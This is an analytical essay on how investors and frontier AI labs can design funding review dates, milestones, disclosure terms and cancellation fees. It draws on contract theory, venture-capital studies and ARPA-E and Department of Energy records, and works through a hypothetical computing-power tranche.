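Interests outside the model can easily outweigh $110,000. For example, the investor may already own shares in the lab. The money it paid for them is gone, but their current value may fall if it withdraws. If stopping would cut that value by more than about $1.4 million and a finished product would prevent the loss, the investor does better to pay for another month after month 13.5. The same threshold applies if the loss comes from a rival taking over the project and getting the product.

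An investor that sells the lab its computers is in a similar position, because part of each payment comes back as profit. In this example, the investor would keep funding the lab if it earned more than about 6 cents on each dollar it paid. Amazon, Google and Nvidia all supply the labs they invest in, so none of them can rely on Senkov's argument to make a review date believable.

When the date comes too early for the investor, stopping is a real loss, which is the opposite of the problem in month 13.5. Only a binding promise can make an investor keep to such a date, as with the secret end of Green and Taylor's probation.

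### What a lab reports when it has promised nothing

The developer can also fail to keep its promise. The developer that Orlov and colleagues study can't commit to future tests, though any test it runs is honest.

Suppose the investor would gain $10 million by continuing with a sound project and lose $10 million by continuing with a dud, and thinks there is a 60% chance of a dud. Without more information, the investor stops. A full test would be worth $4 million, because the investor could continue in the 40% of cases where the project is sound.

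The lab instead runs a weak test that exposes only a third of duds. If the test finds nothing, the chance of a dud falls to 50%, and the investor is barely willing to continue. The lab keeps its funding 80% of the time, and the investor gains nothing on average.

Orlov and colleagues call this "pipetting" because the lab releases information in drops. It stays quiet while its funding is safe and tests only when the investor is about to stop, and then only as much as it must. In their full model, where public news about the project also keeps arriving, a lab that could commit to a plan in advance would instead say nothing for a while and then reveal everything.

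A lab that can't commit to a full test in advance will sometimes run one anyway. Once public news is bad enough, the lab may want to stop if the project is a dud, so it has no reason to run a weak test and the investor can count on a full one. Drug companies similarly sometimes recall their own products without pressure from the regulator. The investor is more willing to wait for that point when the test would settle a more important question. Faster-moving public news also makes the investor more willing to wait, at least if a project that passes is certain to be safe.

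A funder considering discretionary reporting can therefore ask what the lab would lose by continuing a project that won't succeed. A lab that pays part of the cost, or has a better project waiting for its staff, has some reason to find out whether the project is failing and to report it. A lab that depends on the funding has no such reason, and is likely to report when its funding is at risk, with just enough good news to keep it.

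The result changes when the developer wants to hurry the investor into investing, a case Orlov and colleagues also consider. The investor can refuse to move until it knows more, and the developer can't resist providing information to speed things up. In equilibrium the developer reveals everything immediately, which is the best outcome for the investor. So the way funding is set up may matter a great deal, because a lab can profit from silence if money flows until the investor stops it, whereas silence delays the money if the investor has to release each tranche. This depends on evidence the investor can check, since a lab eager for its next tranche would otherwise just claim success.

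*Persuasion and Optimal Stopping* (2024) has a more hopeful result for labs that want to delay a decision. An informed party that likes delay can do as well without a binding promise as with one, but it has to release more information along the way, not merely tell the other side to carry on. In the equilibria that Orlov and colleagues study, by contrast, behaviour depends only on current news and beliefs, so nobody punishes a lab for an earlier broken promise. An investor without a firm reporting clause should at least insist on updates with some content, and treat "on track" as no update.

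### What venture capitalists put in their contracts

Venture capitalists don't always commit to milestones in advance. Bienz and Hirsch (2005), in *The dynamics of venture capital contracts*, collected contract data on 464 funding rounds in 290 German companies and distinguished three arrangements. In milestone financing, the contract sets the conditions for later payments in advance. In round financing, the two sides negotiate again when the company needs more money. Other contracts mix the two.

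The published version, *The Dynamics of Venture Capital Contracts* (2011), reports that companies with no other source of money get more complete conditions for future funding. They need this protection because they have the least bargaining power later on. Once such a company has spent its first round, its investor could demand a much larger share for the second unless the contract had already fixed the terms.

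A commitment to a milestone therefore requires the investor to stop after a miss and to pay after a success. The promise to pay also affects how hard the lab works. In the two-tranche game, suppose the investor always stops after a miss but also drops one in five labs that reach the milestone. Working is then worth $2.8 million to the lab, less than the $3 million it gets by diverting the money.

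Frontier labs with several eager funders resemble the companies at the other end of the German sample. They can safely leave later funding open, and their investors should expect to negotiate again.

Bengtsson and Sensoy (2009), in *Changing the Nexus*, find that contracts for a new funding round keep most of the previous round's provisions on how investors and founders divide the money. A weak review clause that an investor plans to fix in the next round may likewise be carried over instead.

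These studies and the sample that Wolf takes from Kaplan and Strömberg describe contracts, but don't give the share of missed milestones that ended in termination. Gompers describes how venture capitalists drop companies, but a company can lose its funding for many reasons besides one missed date.

### What public funders do after a miss

Better records come from ARPA-E, a US government agency that funds risky energy research with awards averaging $2.3 million. Staff meet each research team every quarter and rate the project green if it is on track, yellow if it has missed milestones but can recover, and red if it has missed a major "go/no-go" milestone and may not recover.

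The National Academies' *ARPA-E's Internal Operations*, drawing on an analysis by Goldstein and Kearney, reports that 39% of projects were rated red in at least one quarter. The chapter gives 25 early terminations among 440 completed projects, but elsewhere it puts the number of completed projects at 234, so the share terminated early is probably between 6% and 11%. All but three of the terminated projects were rated red when they ended. So somewhere between one in eight and one in four of the projects ever rated red were stopped early.

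The usual response was to change the plan. On average, projects ran half a year longer than first agreed and received an extra $0.2 million. At least 45% had a milestone added or deleted. The share with any milestone change is probably higher, because the database didn't reliably record when an existing milestone was given a new target or due date.

Many projects that missed a major milestone did recover, at least in their ratings.

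| Rating this quarter | Red next quarter | Yellow next quarter | Green next quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 66% | 29% | 5% |
| Yellow | 8% | 71% | 21% |
| Green | 1% | 21% | 78% |

A project rated red had about a one in three chance of a better rating three months later. Some of the teams whose ratings improved may have solved their problem, while others may have been given an easier target. Milestone changes and ratings are correlated, but the records don't show which led to which.

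Goldstein and Kearney (2020) find in *Know when to fold ‘em* that staff often changed project timelines, and responded more to poor performance than to strong. Projects that staff had shortened or cut were less likely to produce early results than projects that ended up about the same size without a cut. This is consistent with staff picking out the weaker projects, though losing money could also have hurt the results. Goldstein and Kearney conclude that this kind of management can make public research funding more productive when the funder takes large risks at the start.

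ARPA-E's leniency may not have reduced its teams' effort much. The agency reviews each project closely every quarter, so a team that had stopped working would struggle to hide it. It also runs hundreds of projects and can end one without endangering the rest. An investor with $30 billion at stake in a single lab has neither advantage to the same degree.

Larger energy projects have gone worse. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO) notes in *Plan Needed to Meet Statutory Requirements for Clean Energy Demonstration Projects* (2026) that the Department of Energy spent nearly $472 million on four coal plants with carbon capture that were never built. Officials kept supporting projects that had missed key milestones, and bypassed controls meant to limit the department's losses.

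The department later created an office for such projects and wrote go/no-go reviews into its awards. The terms are strict only for the recipient. At the end of each phase the department may continue, continue with new conditions, or stop, "in its sole discretion". The recipient has no right to the next phase even if it has met every milestone.

Then the office lost 85% of its staff in the first half of 2025. One recipient had submitted everything needed for its review in November 2024. In March 2025 the office told it to proceed, but by July it still didn't have the amended award. Other recipients couldn't start the next phase or use the money for it until the office had reviewed them. A funder can miss a review date because it lacks the staff to hold the review.

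By November 2025 the department had marked 35 of the office's roughly 100 projects for termination. In letters sent in May, it cited reasons including high costs, failure to meet technical requirements and a poor fit with its priorities. Some recipients dispute these reasons. Not all 35 can be counted as missed milestones, and a developer reading the list might conclude that meeting its milestones would not protect it from termination.

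### Ways to make the date hold

Smaller tranches limit how much the investor can lose on any one decision, but they also make each extension easier to grant. Suppose the investor in the two-tranche game responds to a missed milestone by funding one more month. That funding is worth about $0.4 million to the lab, and the extra month gives the lab roughly a 10% chance of reaching the milestone late and getting the $5 million that follows. The extension is therefore worth about $0.9 million to the lab.

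Even a month's grace is too generous, because the lab works in the first year only if it expects an extension worth less than about $0.7 million. If diverting the money were worth $2 million to the lab instead of $3 million, the limit would be $2.1 million, and a month's grace would do no harm. The lab also has to believe that the first extension will be the last, which is hard when the next one costs the investor only $1 million more.

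With an automatic lapse, the commitment ends on the date unless the investor renews it, so the lab can no longer profit from silence. But a lapse removes only the lab's right to the money. The investor is free to pay, as Amazon was with OpenAI, and in the game it would still gain $3 million by doing so.

Replacing the person who makes the decision doesn't remove that gain either. At ARPA-E, 70% of projects had at least one change of program director, and Goldstein and Kearney found no relationship between such a change and early termination. Reputation may do more to keep a funder to the date. A fund that backs 30 labs has a reason to refuse one of them an extension, because the other 29 will hear about it, but a company with one large AI investment has no other labs to consider.

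Having a third party certify the milestone addresses the developer's side of the problem. Orlov and colleagues suggest that drug companies outsource trials to research firms partly to commit themselves to future testing. Their model predicts that outsourced trials will be more informative than in-house ones but come considerably later, so an investor who relies on outside certification would learn more but wait longer.

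A certifier has to be available on the review date. The Department of Energy required independent assessments for projects receiving more than $100 million, but by mid-2025 every member of the assessment team had left and a planned contract with an outside firm had fallen through. A lab and its investor could avoid this by naming a certifier and a substitute at the start and paying the certifier's fee into a separate account.

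The remaining remedy is a cancellation fee. *Flexibility Versus Security in Agency Contracts with Moral Hazard* (Bozzoli and Pommey, 2026) studies an investor that learns of a better use for its money after the developer has done its work. The developer can't see how good the alternative is. If the investor can cancel freely, the developer has less reason to work, since it may never collect its reward. A fee makes the investor more likely to stay.

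The investor in this model sets high fees for projects with a low expected value and may set none for valuable ones, which it would probably finish without a fee to bind it. Bozzoli and Pommey find that the investor's choice is never quite the best for the two sides together, because the investor keeps too many poor projects going and cancels too many good ones. A compulsory minimum fee partly corrects this by protecting the developers of valuable projects.

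A cancellation fee makes stopping more expensive, so it is wrong for an investor that can't bring itself to stop. It does help an investor keep the other promise, to pay after a success. In the game, where the investor drops one in five successful labs, paying each of those labs a fee of about $1.4 million would be enough to make working worthwhile again. The contract should require the fee only if the lab has reached the milestone.

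To keep the investor from extending, the contract would have to charge it more than $3 million for continuing after a missed milestone. An outside party would need the right to collect the charge, because the lab would waive it in return for more funding. Few investors would sign such a clause.

### Allowing for bad luck

In the two-tranche game, 30% of labs that work all year still miss the milestone. Keeping to a firm date ends those projects, which loses $3 million per project, or an average of $0.9 million across all labs that work. The loss may be larger in research that nobody has done before. The National Academies cite work by Manso which suggests that strict termination rules suit incremental improvements, while searching for something new requires tolerance of failure and a long horizon. They also give the example of a lead scientist who falls ill for a few months.

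But a miss can also come from neglect, and Wolf deals with this by treating late success differently from early success. A team that reaches the milestone early gets a long deadline for the next stage. If it gets there late, and someone else could do the second stage, the investor pays the team a bonus and brings in new people. The investor ends the project only after a second, later date. Wolf cites a finding that 40% of start-up chief executives are replaced within the first 40 months. Replacing the team would be harder at a frontier lab, where an investor may have no power over the management and the team may be most of what the investor is paying for.

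An investor can also try to find out why the lab missed the date. Suppose auditors can tell from the lab's accounts and computing records whether it spent the year on the project. The contract could then allow an extension after a miss only if the auditors confirm that the lab spent the year on it. A lab that works gets both tranches, worth $5 million to it, and a lab that diverts the money gets only $3 million. The investor expects to make $5 million before paying the auditors, compared with $4.1 million under a rule that always stops funding after a miss.

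The investor needs the auditors only in the 30% of cases where the lab misses the milestone, so it could pay up to $3 million for each audit and still do as well as with the strict rule. It also has no reason to break the audit rule. When the auditors find that the lab worked, the investor wants to extend, and the contract lets it. When they find that the lab diverted the money, an investor that expects the lab to do so again has no reason to continue.

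Before the first payment, the investor and the lab have to agree on what would justify an extension, how long it would last, and whether there can be a second. One such rule is Feng and colleagues' lottery after a reported setback, which has its odds fixed at the start. If the two sides leave the question until month 12, they will settle it when the lab most needs the money and the investor has $3 million to gain by giving in.

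## Applying the results to a tranche of computing power

To write a review clause before the first payment, the two sides have to describe the programme in numbers. Suppose a cloud company gives a lab computing power to train a new AI model. The milestone comes halfway through, when a small version of the model has to pass an agreed test. The lab then scales that version up into the finished model. All the numbers in this example are invented.

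| Assumption | Value |
|---|---|
| Cost of the computing power (c) | $100 million a month |
| Average length of each stage (1/λ) | 6 months |
| Value of the finished model to the investor (v) | $1.277 billion |
| Final deadline, when a competitor launches (T) | Month 18 |

A stage costs $600 million on average, so κ is 0.47, and λT is 3. Both ratios match the earlier three-year example, so its results carry over with every date halved. The investor would prefer a review in month 4.9, which would give it an expected profit of about $15 million. A lab that writes the terms would announce a review in month 11.7, which leaves the investor just breaking even and brings the lab about $970 million of computing power on average.

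Six months is a plausible length for a stage. The forum user gw cites outside estimates of three to four months for the largest training runs, and infers a gap of five or six months between two recent OpenAI models. But a run with a planned length has almost no chance of finishing in its first weeks, whereas in the model the chance is the same every month. A review in month 4.9 would leave time for only one run of three to four months.

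### If the lab can train something else

These dates assume that the lab uses the computing power for the agreed programme. A cloud company can see how busy its chips are, but the lab may be using them to train a different model, which could be worth nearly as much to it as the money.

By Green and Taylor's formulas, with κ at 0.47 and no final deadline, the investor profits from their contract only if the lab gains less than about 2 cents from each dollar of computing power it diverts. If the lab gained 50 cents, the finished model would have to be worth about $2.3 billion for the investor to profit.

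Keeping the review date secret therefore can't make this deal work. The investor first needs a way to see what the lab is training, such as an outside auditor with access to job records. The remaining calculations assume that the investor has one.

### Changing one assumption at a time

Each row below changes the programme and then applies Senkov's cut-offs.

| Change | κ | λT | What the lab has to offer |
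|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.47 | 3 | A review in month 11.7 |
| Stages take 3 months | 0.235 | 6 | News of completion only |
| Cost doubles | 0.94 | 3 | Nothing would get it funded |
| Cost doubles and stages take 3 months | 0.47 | 6 | News of completion only |
| Competitor launches 3 months earlier | 0.47 | 2.5 | A review in month 4.1 |
| Competitor launches 3 months later | 0.47 | 3.5 | News of completion only |

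If the stage rate doubles, the lab can stay silent until about month 10 and report completion from then on. If the cost doubles instead, the two stages cost $2.4 billion on average, far more than the model is worth. The investor would still pay to finish a programme that has reached its milestone, since the remaining stage would cost only $1.2 billion.

Much smaller changes have the same effects. The lab would no longer need to offer a review if the average stage were four days shorter, and nobody would fund the programme if it were about six days longer. No one can forecast AI research to within a week, so an investor should treat month 11.7 as the result of one guess about speed and recalculate the date for several others.

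### Which way speed and cost are moving

Cotra, Denain and Cunningham found that OpenAI's pretraining loss has fallen about seven times faster since February 2026 than before. If the milestone were a loss target and the stage rate had risen by the same factor, κ would drop from 0.47 to about 0.07.

Most milestones are not loss targets, though. Mowshowitz points out that pretraining barely improved in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, and that OpenAI's progress until late 2025 came almost entirely from training done after pretraining. An investor who estimated the stage rate from the loss would have missed most of that progress, and could now make the opposite mistake.

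Broader measures show a smaller increase. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (nostalgebraist, 2024), a forum thread that is still active, argues that OpenAI and Anthropic each sped up once, by a factor of about two. The thread dates OpenAI's speedup to 2024, around the arrival of reasoning models, and Anthropic's to late 2025. A single doubling would make a review date unnecessary here, but it wouldn't justify an investor's expecting another doubling next year.

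The increase also depends on the test. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds faster progress on three of four measures. The exception is based on WeirdML, which gives a model five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that recent training hasn't focused on that kind of work. An investor should therefore estimate λ from past results on the test in the contract, or on a very similar one.

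AI systems may also speed up the research itself. Thomas Kwa argues in METR's *Notes* that coding agents have more than doubled individual researchers' productivity, based on an eightfold rise in the code Anthropic's contributors merge each day. The stage rate may not double as a result, because faster researchers may still have to wait for the same training runs.

Agents working alone did much less in an earlier test. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports on agents' attempts to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model that people compete to train quickly. The agents were worth using only for the first few thousand dollars of spending, compared with an estimated $250,000 of human effort, and they contributed little progress. METR tested only older models, so this is weak evidence about current ones.

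AI developers' spending on computing is also rising quickly. In *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Josh You puts the company's spending on computing and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. OpenAI's spending is growing about threefold a year. These totals cover much more than one training programme, so they don't show that the same programme costs four times as much as it did a year ago.

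If a competitive programme needed four times the computing power each year while the stage rate only doubled, κ would double every year unless the finished model became more valuable. The evidence indicates that both λ and c are rising, but not which is rising faster. A contract can at least fix the price and quantity of the computing power at the start, which leaves speed as the main unknown.

### When nobody knows the stage rate

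An investor who is unsure of the stage rate can give each possible rate λ_i a probability p_i. Senkov's model has one known rate, so the extension below is not part of it. The extension assumes that both stages share the same rate, that the two sides agree on the probabilities, and that the lab reports completion immediately.

For a known rate, moving the review date t a little later changes the investor's expected profit, V, at the rate

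V′(t) = (λv − 2c)·e^(−λt) − (λv − c)·e^(−λT).

Differentiating again and averaging over the possible rates gives

V″(t) = −v·Σ p_i·λ_i·(λ_i − 2c/v)·e^(−λ_i·t).

The profit curve bends downwards only while the sum is positive. With a single rate, the sum is positive when κ is below one half, as before. With several rates, any rate below 2c/v contributes a negative term. The investor would never have started at such slow rates, and their terms shrink most slowly as t grows. If the investor thinks such a rate is possible, the sum can turn negative at a late enough date.

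Suppose there is a 65% chance that stages take four months on average and a 35% chance that they take twelve. The rates are 0.25 and 0.083 a month, and 2c/v is 0.157. The sum reaches zero at

t = ln(7.09)/(0.25 − 0.083) = 11.8 months.

The latest review date the investor would accept is month 14, which is past that point. A coin toss between months 11 and 17 would give the investor an expected profit of about $1.1 million, while a review fixed at month 14 would give none. The argument that randomizing the date hurts both sides therefore fails here.

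The lab should still announce the date, because the coin toss costs it about $13 million in expected funding. The lab could use the investor's $1.1 million to postpone the average date by three or four days, but it would still be about $11 million worse off.

This also holds beyond the example. As the review moves later, the lab gets less funding for each dollar of profit that the investor gives up: $2.30 in month 12, $1.70 in month 14 and $1.15 in month 17. Choosing the date by lottery means exchanging less profit for funding at the better early rates and more at the worse later rates.

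The exchange gets worse in this way for any mixture of rates. If w_i = p_i·e^(−λ_i·t) and g_i = p_i·e^(−λ_i·T), it does so whenever

2·[Σw_i·Σw_iλ_i² − (Σw_iλ_i)²] + 2·Σw_iλ_i·Σg_iλ_i − Σg_i·Σw_iλ_i²

is positive, and it always is for a review before the final deadline. An investor that writes the terms would also choose a single date, month 4.6 in this example. Uncertainty about speed therefore weakens the argument for certainty without changing what either side should do, at least when the lab gains only from funding.

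When the rate is unknown, the investor also learns from the review about the programme's speed, as well as how much of it remains. A lab that has not reached the milestone in month 14 has an 85% chance of being on the slow path, up from 35% at the start.

### When more computing power means faster progress

So far the stage rate has not depended on the size of the tranche. More computing power usually speeds up AI development, but the gain varies. Davidson (2026) explains in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that some new training methods help little in small runs and much more in large ones. A lab that needs such a method may make no progress with a small tranche.

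Better data can also speed up a lab without extra chips. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models with combinations of each year's public data and model designs from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12 times more efficient, and better designs 3.7 times. The runs were tiny by frontier standards, and the tests were fairly easy, so the ratio could differ at a large lab.

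In the example, doubling the computing power doubles the cost. The investor would fund the larger programme only if the stage rate rose by a factor of at least 1.88. If the factor were above about 1.90, the lab wouldn't have to offer a review date.

If the gain is much smaller, the tranche may already be too large. Suppose half the computing power would slow the lab down by only a third. Then κ falls to 0.35, and the investor would expect to make about $100 million from the halved tranche, with prompt news of completion and no review. It could make at most $15 million from the original programme, so it would gain far more by cutting the tranche than by arguing over the review date.

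### More stages, and revenue along the way

Many training programmes have more than two stages. Suppose the lab splits each six-month stage into two three-month stages. The total work is the same, but no halfway review date now makes the programme worth funding. A lenient date saves too little money, and a strict one stops too many labs that would have finished.

A review of the first short stage after about six weeks would give an expected profit of $5 million and stop 61% of labs. An investor that saw every result would want three reviews, in months 1.7, 12.4 and 16.9, and would expect to make about $6 million. When a project is this close to breaking even, the choice of milestone matters as much as the review date.

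The lab might also sell the small version of its model once it passes the milestone. If those sales pay for part of the second stage, they reduce the investor's cost. About $6 million a month from sales, or 6% of the cost of the computing power, is enough to make a promised review unnecessary.

Early revenue makes the programme easier to fund, but the investor can see sales, so the lab no longer controls when the investor learns of a missed milestone. With $6 million a month at stake, an investor that is free to leave would stop funding the lab at around month 7 if it had no sales, even if the contract named no date.

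### People outside the contract

Programmes that need a review date are barely worth funding, so even a small harm to outsiders can make them a loss overall. Suppose the computing power costs as much to supply as the investor pays, and the lab makes nothing on the side. With the investor's date, the two sides together expect to gain $15 million, and there is a 52% chance of a finished model. The programme is then a loss overall if each finished model does more than about $29 million of harm to other people, which is 2.3% of the model's value to the investor.

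With the lab's date, the chance of a finished model rises to 76% and the investor's expected profit is zero, so any net harm to outsiders makes the programme a loss. Benefits to outsiders count in the programme's favour, and a useful model could easily bring them more than $29 million. The review date that suits the investor and the lab doesn't reflect these harms or benefits.

The date can also cause harm by making the lab hurry. If the lab is still short of the milestone as month 11.7 approaches, reaching it in time is worth about $390 million in further funding, so the lab could be tempted to skip a month of safety tests. The contract can reduce the temptation by making those tests part of the milestone and having an outside evaluator confirm the results.

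Outsiders may want the lab to slow down just when the investor releases more computing power. Kaplan discusses a proposal by Pachocki for labs to adopt common limits based on pretraining loss and other measurements. A lab would not cross a limit until it had reached a set milestone in understanding and monitoring its models. The same test result could then entitle a lab to its next tranche and require it to stop.

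A three-month pause after the milestone, with no payments during it, has the same effect on the investor as a competitor launching three months earlier. The latest review date the investor would accept moves from month 11.7 to month 4.1, and the most it can expect to make falls from $15 million to about $3 million. If the investor had to pay for idle computers during the pause, it wouldn't start the programme.

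A pause meant to protect the public could therefore make the lab hurry before it starts. If the investor and the lab expect a pause, and the competitor has to pause too, they can postpone the final deadline by the same length of time. They can also make the second tranche depend on the monitoring milestone, so that the lab has a reason to work on both milestones.

### Which kind of date to choose

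In Green and Taylor's contract, guaranteed funding ends on a fixed date, but the probation that follows ends at random. Senkov describes the contract's reporting date as fixed, like the one in Senkov's own model. That description fits only the end of guaranteed funding, so it can make the two papers seem to agree more than they do.

The table assumes that each side follows the rule it agreed to. "Innovation" means work towards a result, and "upkeep" means preventing a failure.

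| Who writes the terms | Can the developer divert funding unseen? | Can the investor trust or check the report? | Task | Date favoured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | No | Yes | Innovation | No review if prompt news of completion is enough; otherwise a late announced date |
| Investor | No | Yes | Innovation | An earlier announced date |
| Investor | Yes | Yes | Innovation | An announced date for each stage |
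| Either | Yes | No | Innovation | An announced guarantee, then a secret end date hidden from the developer |
| Investor | Yes, until an inspection | Yes, by inspection | Innovation | Announced inspections at regular intervals |
| Investor | Yes, until an inspection | Yes, by inspection | Upkeep | Surprise inspections, with a quiet period after each if inspectors can miss things |
| Investor | Yes, but the developer pays its own costs | Only the final success | Innovation | Announced bonus dates and no progress reports |

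The fourth row assumes a final deadline that the investor can extend, which the computing example lacks.

Access to the lab's job records and an outside test would move the cloud company's deal from the fourth row to one of the first two. The company would then negotiate an announced review date between months 4.9 and 11.7. It would still need surprise inspections of the lab's security, because security requires ongoing upkeep.
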